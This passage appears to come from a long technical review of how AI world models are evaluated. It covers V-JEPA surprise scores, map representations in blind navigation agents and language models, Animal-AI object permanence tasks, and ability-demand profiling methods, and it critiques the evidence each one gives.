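| V-JEPA 2 Giant | 57.9 | 97.7 |
| VideoMAE-v2 Giant | 49.2 | 95.3 |
| Simple pixel statistics | 50.0 | 79.1 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 |

V-JEPA 2's activations carry a little information about plausibility that the pixel statistics lack. The evidence is weaker for the original videos alone, where the probe scored 54.8% on V-JEPA 2's activations and 51.8% on the pixel statistics, a difference that could be due to chance. All these scores are far below the 85–95% that linear probes reached on the older IntPhys. After seeing the data, the researchers also revised how they divided the scenes, so the 57.9% still needs an independent check.

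The team then compared how far different changes moved the activations. In V-JEPA 2's first layer, a hue shift moved them about eighty times as far as switching from a possible video to its impossible match. In the last layer, it moved them almost four times as far. The researchers found little support for a simple link between these distances and the prediction error's sensitivity to appearance. In the ball experiment, basic facts about each clip, such as its setting and amount of motion, explained 77.1% of the variation in the difference in error between impossible and possible clips. Adding distances between last-layer activations raised this only to 77.4%.

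### Measuring error where the violation happens

Even when an impossible video has the higher error, the extra error may come from a part of the picture where nothing impossible happens. In a second preprint from November 2026, Xu and Cai therefore measured the error only where and when the violation is visible. In earlier infant research, Henny Yeung and colleagues found that where infants look can reveal a reaction that total looking time misses.

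The method compares the two videos of a matched pair.

1. The violation begins at the first frame in which the object's masks differ between the two videos.
2. From then on, the violation region consists of the pixels where the masks differ. If a ball is present in one video and missing from the other, the region is the area the ball covers.
3. Every patch of the picture that overlaps this region counts as a violation patch.
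4. The local surprise score is the usual difference in average error, impossible minus possible, over the violation patches only. The global score uses every patch.

A positive score counts as correct. In one pair from Physical Concepts, the local score was +0.069 and the global score was −0.017. To see how this can happen, suppose that 6 of the 196 patches in a frame are violation patches, with an average difference of +0.07, and that the other 190 have an average difference of −0.02 (these numbers are invented). The global score is then

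(6 × 0.07 − 190 × 0.02) / 196 = −0.017.

The background outweighs a clear signal at the violation because it covers so much more of the picture. In another pair, the global score over the whole picture was correct but barely positive (+0.0007), even though the local score at the violation was negative (−0.032).

Xu and Cai counted how often the measures disagreed for a V-JEPA model they were training on BabyView, a set of head-camera videos from children aged 6 to 36 months. At training step 10,000, the model's results on 150 pairs from Physical Concepts were as follows.

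| | Global score correct | Global score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Local score correct | 47 | 24 |
| Local score wrong | 19 | 60 |

The two measures disagreed on 43 of the 150 pairs (28.7%). Local accuracy was (47 + 24) / 150 = 47.3% and global accuracy was (47 + 19) / 150 = 44.0%, neither of which is better than guessing. This weakens the example considerably, because if the model hasn't learned to detect the violations, both scores may be mostly noise, and noisy scores often disagree.

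The comparison is more useful for models that seem to succeed. The V-JEPA model that Su and colleagues trained on SAYCam got about 80% of the continuity pairs right on the global measure but only 54% on the local one. A larger V-JEPA, trained on the usual mix of internet videos, went from about 68% on the global measure to 73% on the local one. So the model with the better global score did much worse at the place where the ball should have been. All four models in the study scored below 50% on directional inertia, whichever measure Xu and Cai used.

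Local scores have a weakness too, because some of the error outside the violation region may still be a response to the violation. Attention mixes information between patches, so a missing ball can change the representation of the background around it. Xu and Cai's maps fit this possibility, since the differences spread beyond the region most clearly in the two models with the most training.

Local scores can also depend on ordinary motion. In one IntPhys pair, three of the four models had a lower error at the violation on the impossible video than on the possible one. Xu and Cai suggest that the impossible video was easier to predict because it had no moving object at that point, while the possible video did. They haven't tested this explanation, but it would fit what Hristov and colleagues found with the falling ball.

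### Changes during BabyView training

Xu and Cai repeated the comparison at checkpoints throughout the BabyView training. The local and global measures agreed on about 89% of the Physical Concepts pairs before training, about 59% at step 12,000, and about 89% again at the final step, 83,250. High agreement is therefore not evidence of physical knowledge. The measures also count as agreeing when both are wrong.

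Among the pairs that both measures got right, the average local score rose over the same period, while the average global score stayed low. Xu and Cai describe this as growing confidence, but the average includes only correct pairs, whose scores are positive by definition. If training spread the scores out in both directions, this average would rise even if the model learned no physics. Accuracy is the better guide, and it hardly changed. It was still close to 50% on Physical Concepts at the end, and rose from about 50% to the mid-50s on IntPhys.

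These results don't show that children's videos are poor training material. The BabyView model saw about 2.7 million clips during training, counting repeats, compared with roughly 277 million for the larger V-JEPA, and its encoder had about a seventh as many parameters.

### What matched comparisons can defend

Supporters of VoE scores can reply that the benchmarks never required judging a video by its raw error. *IntPhys* (2018), the paper that introduced the benchmark of that name, defines two measures. The relative error rate is the share of matched sets in which the possible videos score as less plausible than the impossible ones. The absolute error rate depends on a single ranking of all the videos, so it rises when some scenes are harder to predict than others. Garrido and colleagues likewise treat judging single videos as much harder than comparing pairs.

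The researchers also knew that physically possible events can raise V-JEPA's error. For example, an object entering the scene causes a spike because the model can't predict its arrival from the earlier frames. On IntPhys, they could reduce such spikes by calculating the error with several context lengths and keeping the lowest value at each starting frame.

This defence holds against some of the new findings. The colour and still-frame results cast little doubt on V-JEPA's scores on well-matched pairs, because the videos in each pair share colours and scenery. They cast more doubt on LeWorldModel's teleport test, which compared a disturbed run with an undisturbed one. The false alarms don't undermine the paired scores, because those scores don't use a threshold. But they matter for anyone using prediction error to find impossible events in single videos or to reward a system for producing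 plausible ones.

The falling-ball result partly holds up against the defence, because it came from paired clips with identical beginnings. The model would seem to understand support on a benchmark with only the gap scenes, and to have learned the opposite of the rule on one with only the platform scenes. A set with all four clips avoids both mistakes, because a model that reacts only to stopping gets one pair right and the other wrong, and so scores 50%. The matched sets of four in Physical Concepts and IntPhys 2 avoid these mistakes in the same way.

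GRASP's pairs may lack this protection, which matters for interpreting V-JEPA's 98% on the support test. If the impossible videos in that test mostly show objects that stay up when they should fall, higher prediction error when objects stop could explain much of the score. Testing each motion in each setting, as Hristov and colleagues did, would settle the question.

Matching the videos doesn't answer the objection about location, because the two videos in a pair can still differ in error far from the violation, and a global score counts those differences too. The SAYCam model's drop from 80% to 54% occurred on Physical Concepts, whose videos are among the most carefully matched.

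## Spatial maps in the memory of blind navigation agents

Unlike a video model, an agent that moves through a house chooses a route, which gives researchers another behaviour to measure. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents to cross unfamiliar houses without sight, hearing or touch. They then looked for a map of the house in the agents' memories.

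### The task, and why the agents are blind

Each run takes place in a 3D scan of a real building. The agent gets the position of a goal relative to its starting point, such as five metres ahead and two to the left. At each step it can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 2,000 steps.

The agent senses only its egomotion, which is how far it has moved and turned. The simulator adds up these movements without error, so the agent always has its exact position relative to the start. The agent has no information about the walls and furniture between itself and the goal.

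Animals can find their way without a map by using landmarks, the stars or a trail of scent, so a researcher who sees an animal take a shortcut has to rule these out. The blind agents can't use any of them. The test houses are also new to them, so anything an agent learns about a particular house must come from its own movements during that run. The designers also didn't build in a map. The network is an LSTM, a general-purpose network with a running memory, and training rewarded it for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it.

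Wijmans and colleagues trained the agents in 483 buildings and tested them on 1,008 runs in 18 others. Besides the success rate, they measured path efficiency. If *d* is the length of the shortest path and *l* is the length of the agent's path, a successful run scores

efficiency = *d* / max(*d*, *l*),

and a failed run scores zero. An agent that walks 16 metres when 10 would do scores 0.625.

| Agent | Success (%) | Path efficiency (%) |
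|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1 | 62.9 |
| Wall-following algorithm, told which way to turn | 100 | 46.0 |
| Agent with a depth camera | 94.0 | 83.0 |

The wall-following algorithm heads straight for the goal until it hits something, then follows the wall until it gets past. Its main difficulty is choosing between left and right, so the researchers gave it the better direction every time. It always reached the goal, but by longer routes than the blind agent took without that help. The blind agent must therefore be doing more than following walls, although it spends most of each run near a wall.

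The agent also needs its memory. When the researchers limited the network to the current step, it almost never reached the goal, even though it still had its own position and the goal's. Performance improved as they let it use more past steps, up to about 1,000, in which an agent covers 89 metres on average. The 1,000-step figure is uncertain because the network had trained with its full memory and may handle a shortened one badly. Agents trained from the start with a limited memory did better than expected from this test, but even those with 256 steps, the most the researchers could feasibly train, did worse than the unrestricted agent.

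### A collision detector in ten units

A blind agent has to find walls by bumping into them, but it has no collision sensor. It can only infer a collision when it tries to move forward and its position changes less than it should. Wijmans and colleagues trained a linear probe to read from the agent's memory whether the last action had caused a collision, and it was 98% accurate on new data. A second probe, which used only the ten most heavily weighted of the memory's 3,072 units, was 96% accurate.

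The researchers compare the probe's 98% accuracy with 50% for guessing, which is too low a baseline. Turning on the spot never causes a collision, so a probe that always predicted "no collision" would probably score above 50%. Even so, 98% is high enough that the memory very likely carries information about collisions.

A t-SNE plot of the ten units showed four clusters: one for collisions, one for forward moves that met no obstacle, and two for turns. The network receives its previous action as input, which could be enough to separate turns from forward moves. The separation between blocked and unblocked moves is more informative, since the network has to compare positions to detect it. But the researchers had picked these units because they were useful for predicting collisions, so the plot adds little to the probe's result. A stronger test would disable the ten units and check whether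 the agent stops following walls.

### Transplanting a memory

To test whether the memory held the layout of the house as well as the last collision, Wijmans and colleagues adapted an experiment that Emil Menzel published in 1973. A person carried each chimpanzee around an enclosure and let it see where food was hidden. Once free, the chimpanzees took shortcuts between the hiding places instead of retracing the person's route.

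The version for agents uses two networks with the same design.

1. The first agent travels from a start S to a target T in a house that neither agent has encountered.
2. The researchers copy its memory at the moment it arrives.
3. They place a second agent at S, with the copied memory in place of an empty one.
4. The second agent travels from S to T, or in another version from T back to S.

The second agent is trained separately to use memories of this kind. Nothing it does affects the first agent, so the first agent has no incentive to store information for a successor.

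The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first. This difference overstates the value of the memory, because second agents that started with an empty memory also did better than the first agent, at around 72%. One reason is that the researchers excluded the 5% of runs in which the first agent had failed, which by itself raises the first agent's efficiency to about 66%. Another may be that the second agent started out facing the way the first had faced on arrival, which could give it information about the route. The 13-point gap between a transplanted memory and an empty one is the fairer estimate of what the memory contributed.

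In another control, the researchers moved an untrained network along the first agent's path and used its memory instead. This memory helped no more than an empty one, so the first agent must have learned to store something useful. The first agent's memory also worked equally well in both directions, which a stored list of actions would not easily explain.

Wijmans and colleagues conclude that a blind agent's memory is as valuable as vision, because the best agents with cameras reach only 84% on the original task. But the agents with cameras were entering the house for the first time, while the second blind agent had a record of a complete journey between the same two points.

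### The shortcuts, and what the memory leaves out

Most of the improvement seems to come from skipping detours. The researchers went through 216 runs and marked by hand every detour, where an agent had gone out and come back in a rough loop. They found at least one in 62% of the runs, and the average detour was about eight metres long. To measure how much the second agent cut out, they took the average distance from points on the first agent's path to the second's path, and subtracted the average distance from points on the second's path to the first's. A detour that only the first agent made raises this difference. It was 0.52 when the second agent had a transplanted memory, 0.21 when its memory was empty, and 0.23 when its memory came from an untrained network.

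The second agent also crossed floor that the first had never visited, for example by cutting diagonally across a room when the first had gone along two of its sides. In runs where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first's path on the way to T, and 0.55 metres on the way back to S. These distances are one or two steps, and an agent with an empty memory would also stray from the first agent's path, so they are weak evidence that the memory marks unvisited floor as free.

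Detours are also hard to recover from the agent's memory. Wijmans and colleagues trained decoders to predict an agent's earlier positions from its memory. For positions 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for a decoder given the memory from a different run. But the decoders made systematic errors about detours. In one plotted example, the decoder's confidence dropped along the loop and stayed high along the rest of the path.

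So the memory selectively keeps the parts of the journey that help in reaching the goal. This makes the shortcuts weaker evidence of a map, because a record of the route with its loops removed would let a second agent skip the detours in both directions without representing the whole house.

### Decoding a floor plan

A floor plan would be better evidence, because it includes places that are not on the route. Wijmans and colleagues trained a second network, a decoder, to draw one from the agent's final memory. The decoder marked each square of a 96 × 96 grid as free or blocked, but only within 2.5 metres of where the agent had been. They scored the drawings by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two shapes share divided by the total area they cover. If a house has 40 free squares and the decoder marks 36 as free, of which 19 are correct, the IoU is 19 / (40 + 36 − 19), or 33%.

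The average over 5,000 runs was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained ones. The trained agents' memories clearly hold more about the layout, but a 32.5% average means the drawings were rough, and some were badly wrong.

Some of the plan may also come from the decoder. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. Either the agent had inferred the second wall, or the decoder had learned from other houses that corridors have two sides. The researchers acknowledge that the memory isn't enough to produce the plan without such knowledge of how houses are built. Giving the same decoder a plain list of the agent's positions and collisions would help distinguish these explanations. If it drew equally good plans from the list, the memory would not need to contain more than the route.

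The result did not clearly extend to agents with depth cameras. Decoders did slightly worse with trained agents' memories than with untrained agents' by IoU (40.1% against 42.9%), but better by a measure that gives free and blocked squares equal weight (61.8% against 53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues suggest that an agent that can see the room has less need to remember it. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) later found that the memory of a physical robot with cameras held some of the structure of its surroundings.

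Wijmans said in an interview for Georgia Tech's *Like Humans and Animals, AI Agents Find Their Way Through Memory* that mammals, insects and now AI agents all build maps, so mapping may be the natural solution to navigation. But the paper notes that biologists still dispute whether insects have maps, and that its agents don't have cognitive maps in the strict sense, which requires an animal to reach a goal without being told where it is starting from. The simulator gave the agents their position at every step. When the researchers withheld this from the second agent, it could often still complete journeys of up to five metres from memory alone.

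### An agent that learned one house

Wijmans and colleagues also trained agents in a single house each, with coordinates that always referred to the same places. In that house, the agents reached the goal every time and took almost perfect shortest paths, with an efficiency of 99%, instead of following walls. They never reached the goal in a new house.

These agents had learned which way to go from each position in one building, and their competence did not extend to others. Tests in that building alone would have ranked them well above the general agent, which scored 62.9%. The experiment changed two things at once, since the general agents had many houses and also coordinates that reset on every run. With fixed coordinates, an agent can store the best move for each position in its weights, but those moves are useless in any other building.

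The kind of path in the training data can also affect whether a model forms a map. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and Spens (2025) trained small language models on paths through grids. A model trained on random walks developed a map-like system of coordinates, while those trained to produce shortest paths relied more on heuristics suited to that task. This seems to conflict with the results for the blind agents, which formed their maps by pursuing goals. A possible explanation is that the blind agents had to explore to find the goal, whereas training data made up of optimal paths contains no wrong turns.

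### A language model on a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural tests and internal probes to study GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model moves through a square grid one step at a time. Unlike the blind agents, it gets the whole layout as text, with one symbol per cell. The researchers provided the full layout partly because language models, including the leading ones, did poorly when they could see only part of a grid, often returning to cells they had already visited.

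The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells and from no walls to a full maze. The share of moves that lay on a shortest path fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% without walls to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which is good evidence that the model hadn't just learned to favour certain directions.

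The model was less robust to distraction. When a grid contained a key but no door to open, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that this comes from an association in the training data, since keys are usually useful in games.

To look for an internal map, the researchers trained a probe on activations from the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. Given these activations and the coordinates of one cell, the probe had to predict whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. An MLP probe was right for about 70% of cells. It usually placed the agent and goal within two steps of their true positions but identified walls poorly. A linear probe reached 39.1% accuracy on grids where the MLP reached 75.7%, and Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly.

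That doesn't follow, because this linear probe could not have read a map in any form. Its score for "the agent is at (*x*, *y*)" is

**w** · **h** + *ux* + *vy* + *b*,

where **h** is the activations. The activations add the same amount to the score of every cell, so the probe ranks the cells in the same order on every grid, wherever the agent is. A fairer linear probe would have separate weights for each cell. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) used one on small, partly revealed grids of 25 cells. For GPT-OSS-20B, the same model, it identified 96.3% of cells as free, blocked or unrevealed, and got the entire map right 72.2% of the time. Guessing the most common content of each position gave about 61% of cells and no complete maps. These grids are much smaller, but the result shows that the model can encode a map linearly.

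### Do the moves follow the decoded map?

Arghal and colleagues then compared the model's moves with the maps they had decoded. If the model makes a wrong move because its internal map is wrong, the move should be a good one on that map.

| Wall density | Moves optimal on the true grid (%) | Moves optimal on the decoded map (%) | Wrong moves that were optimal on the decoded map (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
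| 0.0 | 100.0 | 94.6 | – |
| 0.2 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| 0.4 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 82.4 |
| 0.6 | 87.3 | 80.3 | 49.6 |
| 0.8 | 84.4 | 75.4 | 47.8 |
| 1.0 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 37.4 |

On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers take this to mean that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

The figure needs a baseline, because a blank map showing only the agent and the goal might "explain" many of the same errors. Suppose the goal is up and to the right, and the model moves right into a dead end. Moving right is optimal on any map that leaves out the wall, and the probe often missed walls. The true grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did at every density but one. If the decoded map were an accurate copy of what guides the model, it should have predicted those moves at least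 as well as the true grid.

Another reason for doubt comes from interventions in which the researchers replaced activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choice of move changed only when they did this in all layers at once, and only at the grid symbols or just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probe had decoded the map had no effect. The model can still read the grid in its prompt, so it may never use the copy that the probe found. The memory transplant is stronger evidence because a blind agent has no second source for its map.

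Similar transplants can work in language models when they replace the right activations. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) moved a name's activations from one family tree to another, and the models answered as if that person held the corresponding place in the new family.

After GPT-OSS-20B reasoned about its move, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while a different probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model replaces general information about the grid with what it needs for the next step. Detours similarly disappeared from the blind agents' memory, although those agents could not look at the house again.

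### Maps from pictures

Multimodal models, which take pictures as well as text, have more trouble. *Theory of Space* (2026) had models explore an environment and then asked them for a map of it. The models showed promise in text environments but had severe limitations in visual ones. But asking for a map can understate what a model has encoded. *CueClash* (2026) trained linear probes on two vision-language models and recovered the layout of a scene far more accurately than the models could draw it. In those two models, at least, much of the spatial information reaches the language model but is lost before the map is drawn.

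## Object permanence tests for agents that act

An agent that has to fetch a hidden reward must notice the reward, remember where it went and find a way there without being told its position. The blind navigation agents were given the position of their goal at every step, and V-JEPA's surprise score depends only on a prediction, which the model never has to act on.

The acting test is more demanding but harder to interpret. An agent may fail because it doesn't represent the hidden reward, or because it can't climb a ramp. It may also succeed without representing the reward, for instance by looking behind every wall it comes to. But if an agent succeeds by remembering where the reward went, it has used that memory to choose its actions, which a probe alone can't establish.

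An agent also has to combine several skills. Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI* that benchmarks tend to test one part of object understanding at a time, while designers supply the output of the other parts. PLATO, for example, received object masks.

### A virtual animal laboratory

Animal-AI is a simulated 3D arena for giving AI systems the kinds of tests that psychologists give animals. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced it, and Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) describe a later version. The arena is 40 units wide, and the agent is one unit across. The agent gains reward by touching green or yellow balls, loses a little at every time step, and fails if it touches a red "death zone". Researchers build tasks by adding objects such as walls, ramps and tunnels.

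O-PIAAGETS (Object-Permanence in Animal-AI: Generalisable Test Suites) is a library of over 12,000 object permanence tasks for this arena. Its cup task comes from a test for primates. The agent watches a reward drop behind one of three walls, then chooses a ramp. Each ramp lets the agent into one hiding place but not out again, so it can't try them all. In the control version, the walls are transparent or missing. An agent that fails both versions may just have trouble using ramps, while one that fails only the hidden version probably struggles with hidden objects. A related grid task drops the reward into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor, which are shallow in the control version.

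The chick task comes from Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara's experiments on day-old chicks. The agent can't move while a reward rolls from the centre of the arena towards one side. In some versions, the lights go out before the reward has got closer to either side, and when they come back on, the reward is behind a wall. The agent has to infer the reward's location from the direction it was rolling, or from the fact that only one wall is large enough to hide it. In the control version, the reward stays visible.

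The tasks work best together, because each defeats a simple strategy that can pass the other.

| Strategy | Cup and grid tasks | Chick tasks with a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Go to where the reward was last visible | Works | Fails |
| Go behind the largest wall | Fails | Often works |

The second strategy fails on the cup task because the three walls are equally wide, and on the grid task because there are no walls. An agent that switched between the two strategies could pass many tasks of both kinds, so a good score on both wouldn't be conclusive.

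### Children, trained agents and fixed rules

*Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Voudouris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares children with agents that learn from reward. Thirty children aged four to seven played up to 51 tasks, and the agents played 4,202.

Voudouris and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms. PPO makes rewarded actions more likely without learning a model of the environment. Dreamer-v3 learns a world model that predicts future states and rewards. They trained five versions of each on different sets of tasks. They also tested random agents and a "heuristic" agent with fixed rules: approach any visible reward, move away from death zones and go round walls. The heuristic agent can't remember an object that has gone out of sight, so they counted a trained agent's score as robust evidence of object permanence only if it beat the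 scores of both the heuristic and random agents.

The table gives the percentage of tasks passed. Version 1 of each algorithm trained only on basic tasks, such as walking around an obstacle to reach a reward. Dreamer 3 also trained on all the control tasks, and Dreamer 4 on 300 control tasks and 300 hidden-reward tasks.

| Agent | Basic | Cup, visible | Cup, hidden | Grid, visible | Grid, hidden | Chick, visible | Chick, hidden |
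|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 98.6 | 47.2 | 60.8 | 70.8 | 69.2 | 70.8 | 68.2 |
| Heuristic | 98.5 | 41.8 | 11.5 | 58.0 | 3.9 | 68.4 | 48.6 |
| Dreamer 1 | 80.5 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 44.2 | 3.7 | 12.9 | 6.7 |
| Dreamer 3 | 18.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 70.4 | 5.7 | 40.6 | 21.4 |
| Dreamer 4 | 11.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 20.8 | 5.7 | 26.6 | 25.4 |
| PPO 1 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 28.3 | 0.0 | 11.6 | 0.0 |
| Random | 34.4 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 3.1 |

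The grid task provides the clearest evidence that the trained agents lack object permanence. Dreamer 1 had never trained on either version, but it got the visible reward in 44.2% of tasks and the hidden one in only 3.7%. Dreamer 3's drop is even larger, but it had trained on the visible tasks, so part of the drop may come from unfamiliarity with the hidden ones. The cup task is much less informative. No trained agent passed more than 6.5% of the visible versions, which is fewer than the random agents passed, so the trained agents may have failed the hidden versions because of the ramps.

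On the chick task, Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4 found the hidden reward far more often than the random agents. But the heuristic agent found it about twice as often as they did, so an agent can match their scores without object permanence. The heuristic agent presumably went round a wall and then saw the reward, and the Dreamer agents may have done something similar. Voudouris and colleagues analysed the agents' paths but left the results out of this short paper, so we don't know how the agents that passed found the reward. An agent that remembers where the reward is should head for the correct side from the start, while one that is searching should often go to the wrong side first. Probes could also test whether the reward's position can still be read from Dreamer's world model during the blackout.

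Extra training also seems to have damaged some basic skills. Dreamer 3 trained for four times as many steps as Dreamer 1 but did worse than the random agents on the basic tasks. As Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge, the results therefore apply to these particular agents and training programmes, not to PPO and Dreamer-v3 in general.

The children did about as well with hidden rewards as with visible ones. Their low score on the visible cup task comes from a single tutorial task, which they did before they had much practice. Overall pass rates rose from 67.9% among the four-year-olds to 86.0% among the seven-year-olds, of whom there were only three.

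### Calculating a competence boundary

A pass rate combines everything a task requires. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, propose a way to separate the requirements. Each task has demands, each agent has abilities, and the chance of success depends on the margin between them. With one ability and one demand, the formula is

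P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − demand))).

Suppose the demand is the distance to a visible reward, and an agent's navigation ability is 4 (the numbers here are invented). At demand 2, the margin is 2 and the agent succeeds 88% of the time. At demand 6, the margin is −2 and it succeeds 12% of the time. The competence boundary is at demand 4, where the margin is zero and the agent succeeds 50% of the time.

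The 50% point is a convention. A 90% success rate requires a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2, so someone who needs that rate should rely on the agent only up to a demand of 1.8.

Most tasks require several abilities, and often one can't make up for another. An agent that remembers where the reward is will still fail if it can't climb the ramp, so Burden and colleagues multiply the probabilities of success on each part of the task. Suppose an agent passes 88% of visible cup tasks and 44% of hidden ones, and the ramps are equally hard in both. The object permanence part then has a success probability of 0.44/0.88, or 50%, which means that the agent's object permanence ability equals the demand of the hidden tasks. Without the visible tasks, we couldn't tell how much of the failure came from the ramps.

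The method uses Bayes' rule to estimate abilities from results. Suppose an agent's ability is equally likely to be 2 or 6, and the agent succeeds on a task with a demand of 4. This success had a 12% chance if the ability is 2 and an 88% chance if it is 6, so the probability that the ability is 6 rises from 50% to 88%. Burden and colleagues' software does the same kind of calculation for a continuous range of values and several abilities at once, and returns an estimate and a standard deviation for each ability. It needs results from only one agent, whereas many psychometric methods need results from a whole population.

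The researchers first applied the method to 68 entrants in the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents faced tasks they hadn't trained on. Two entrants, Thursday and MadStorks, had similar pass rates of 30% and 28%. Thursday's estimated navigation ability was higher (0.71 against 0.39), but the standard deviations were 0.50 and 0.33, so it isn't clear that Thursday was the better navigator. If it was, its stronger estimated bias towards the right could explain why its pass rate was hardly any higher.

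### Testing the method on agents with known abilities

Nobody knew the true abilities of the competition entrants, so Burden and colleagues split into two teams for a second test. Team A invented 30 synthetic agents, with rules that set each agent's chance of passing each of 2,188 tasks. Team B received the results but not the rules, and estimated seven abilities for each agent: object permanence, memory, vision, moving on flat ground, and handling ramps, platforms and lava.

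Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly. It did especially well with agents that had object permanence and one specific weakness, such as lava. With abilities rescaled from 0 to 1, the typical error for object permanence was 0.28, but only 0.13 for the 13 agents whose rules used only what Team B's model included.

Two agents were "fraudsters" without object permanence. They went to the place where the reward had last been visible, which was enough for one to pass 99% of the tasks and the other 94%. Team B concluded that both had object permanence. The model's estimate for them was the same as for an agent that passed every task, with an equally small standard deviation.

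The mix of tasks explains much of this error. The fraudsters' strategy fails only on some of the chick tasks, and just 36 of the 2,188 tasks were chick tasks with a hidden reward. Burden and colleagues suggest giving these tasks more weight when an agent does well on everything else. It could also help to record, for every task, whether going to the last visible position works, so that the model can estimate how much an agent relies on that strategy.

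The researchers also tested how well the profiles predicted results on new tasks. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure). Perfect predictions score 0, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. For an agent that usually failed when there was lava, the profile's predictions scored 0.067, while predictions based on the agent's overall pass rate scored 0.250.

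Good predictions can come from a wrong explanation, however. One synthetic agent could find hidden rewards in cup tasks but not in other types of task. Team B's model had no information about task types, and the cup tasks were the only hidden-reward tasks without platforms, so Team B concluded that the agent had low object permanence and trouble with platforms. This profile scored an almost perfect 0.012 on new tasks because platforms and task type were still correlated. Its predictions would have been wrong for a cup task with a platform.

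### Language models in the arena

In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) let three language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) control the Animal-AI agent. The models received pictures of the arena and wrote short scripts that told the agent how far to move or turn. They attempted 40 tasks in ten levels, with three trials each. The researchers compared them with 59 children aged six to ten who had played the same tasks.

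The models passed some tasks on the first two levels, which involve fetching rewards and choosing between them. They succeeded only occasionally on the object permanence level, and the children did better on every level. Showing the models a worked example made no notable difference overall on the first three levels.

These results reveal little about object permanence in language models. The models already had trouble with ordinary obstacles. They also received a picture only after each script had finished, so a model that turned the agent halfway round could miss a reward at the agent's side. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the agent may have been harder than the cognitive part of some tasks. All three models date from 2024, so their scores are also a poor guide to current systems.

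### Ability scales for language models

Comparing abilities with demands also works for written questions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and reasoning about other minds. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or above. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and the researchers tested 15 language models on the questions. In the paper's example, a system with abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) on four scales should fail a question with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0), because its second ability is too low.

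To measure an ability, the researchers plot a model's success rate against the demand on one scale, leaving out questions that make a higher demand on any other scale. They fit a curve, and the model's ability is roughly the level of demand at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of the selected questions about natural science correctly, and its ability was 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would reduce its accuracy to below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would be the same.

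The estimates for the strongest models are less certain. Some exceed 5, the top of the measured range. To fit the curves, the researchers added an artificial point at demand 20 with a success rate of zero and gave it half the total weight, so any estimate above 5 depends partly on this assumption.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on the demand ratings to predict which questions each model would get right. They measured the chance that a correctly answered question receives a higher predicted probability than an incorrectly answered one, where guessing gives 50%. The classifier averaged 84% on familiar kinds of question, 81% on new tasks and 75% on new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions matched the 84% but fell to 79% on new tasks. The classifier's results support the ratings more directly than they support the ability estimates, because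 it was trained on the ratings.

Nature published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. Other researchers have adapted the scales. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of them to choose smaller test sets that are cheaper to run.

### Who chooses the demands?

In these methods the analyst chooses the demands, so the profile can only contain abilities that the analyst thought of. When Team B's model lacked a relevant feature, the team attributed the resulting failures to a weakness in another ability. When the model lacked a strategy, the team wrongly concluded that the fraudsters had object permanence.

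Burden and colleagues recommend revising the model whenever the standard deviations are large, since this can mean that an ability or bias is missing from it. That would help in some cases, but the fraudsters' standard deviations were small, so researchers who followed this advice would have had no reason to look again.

Zhou and colleagues can cite the agreement between raters, since GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people. This shows that the scales are clear, but a question might be hard for a language model for a reason that none of the scales describes. The predictions on new benchmarks are better evidence, because arbitrary ratings would be unlikely to improve them. But they can't justify all 18 scales, since the researchers found that six were enough for comparable predictions.

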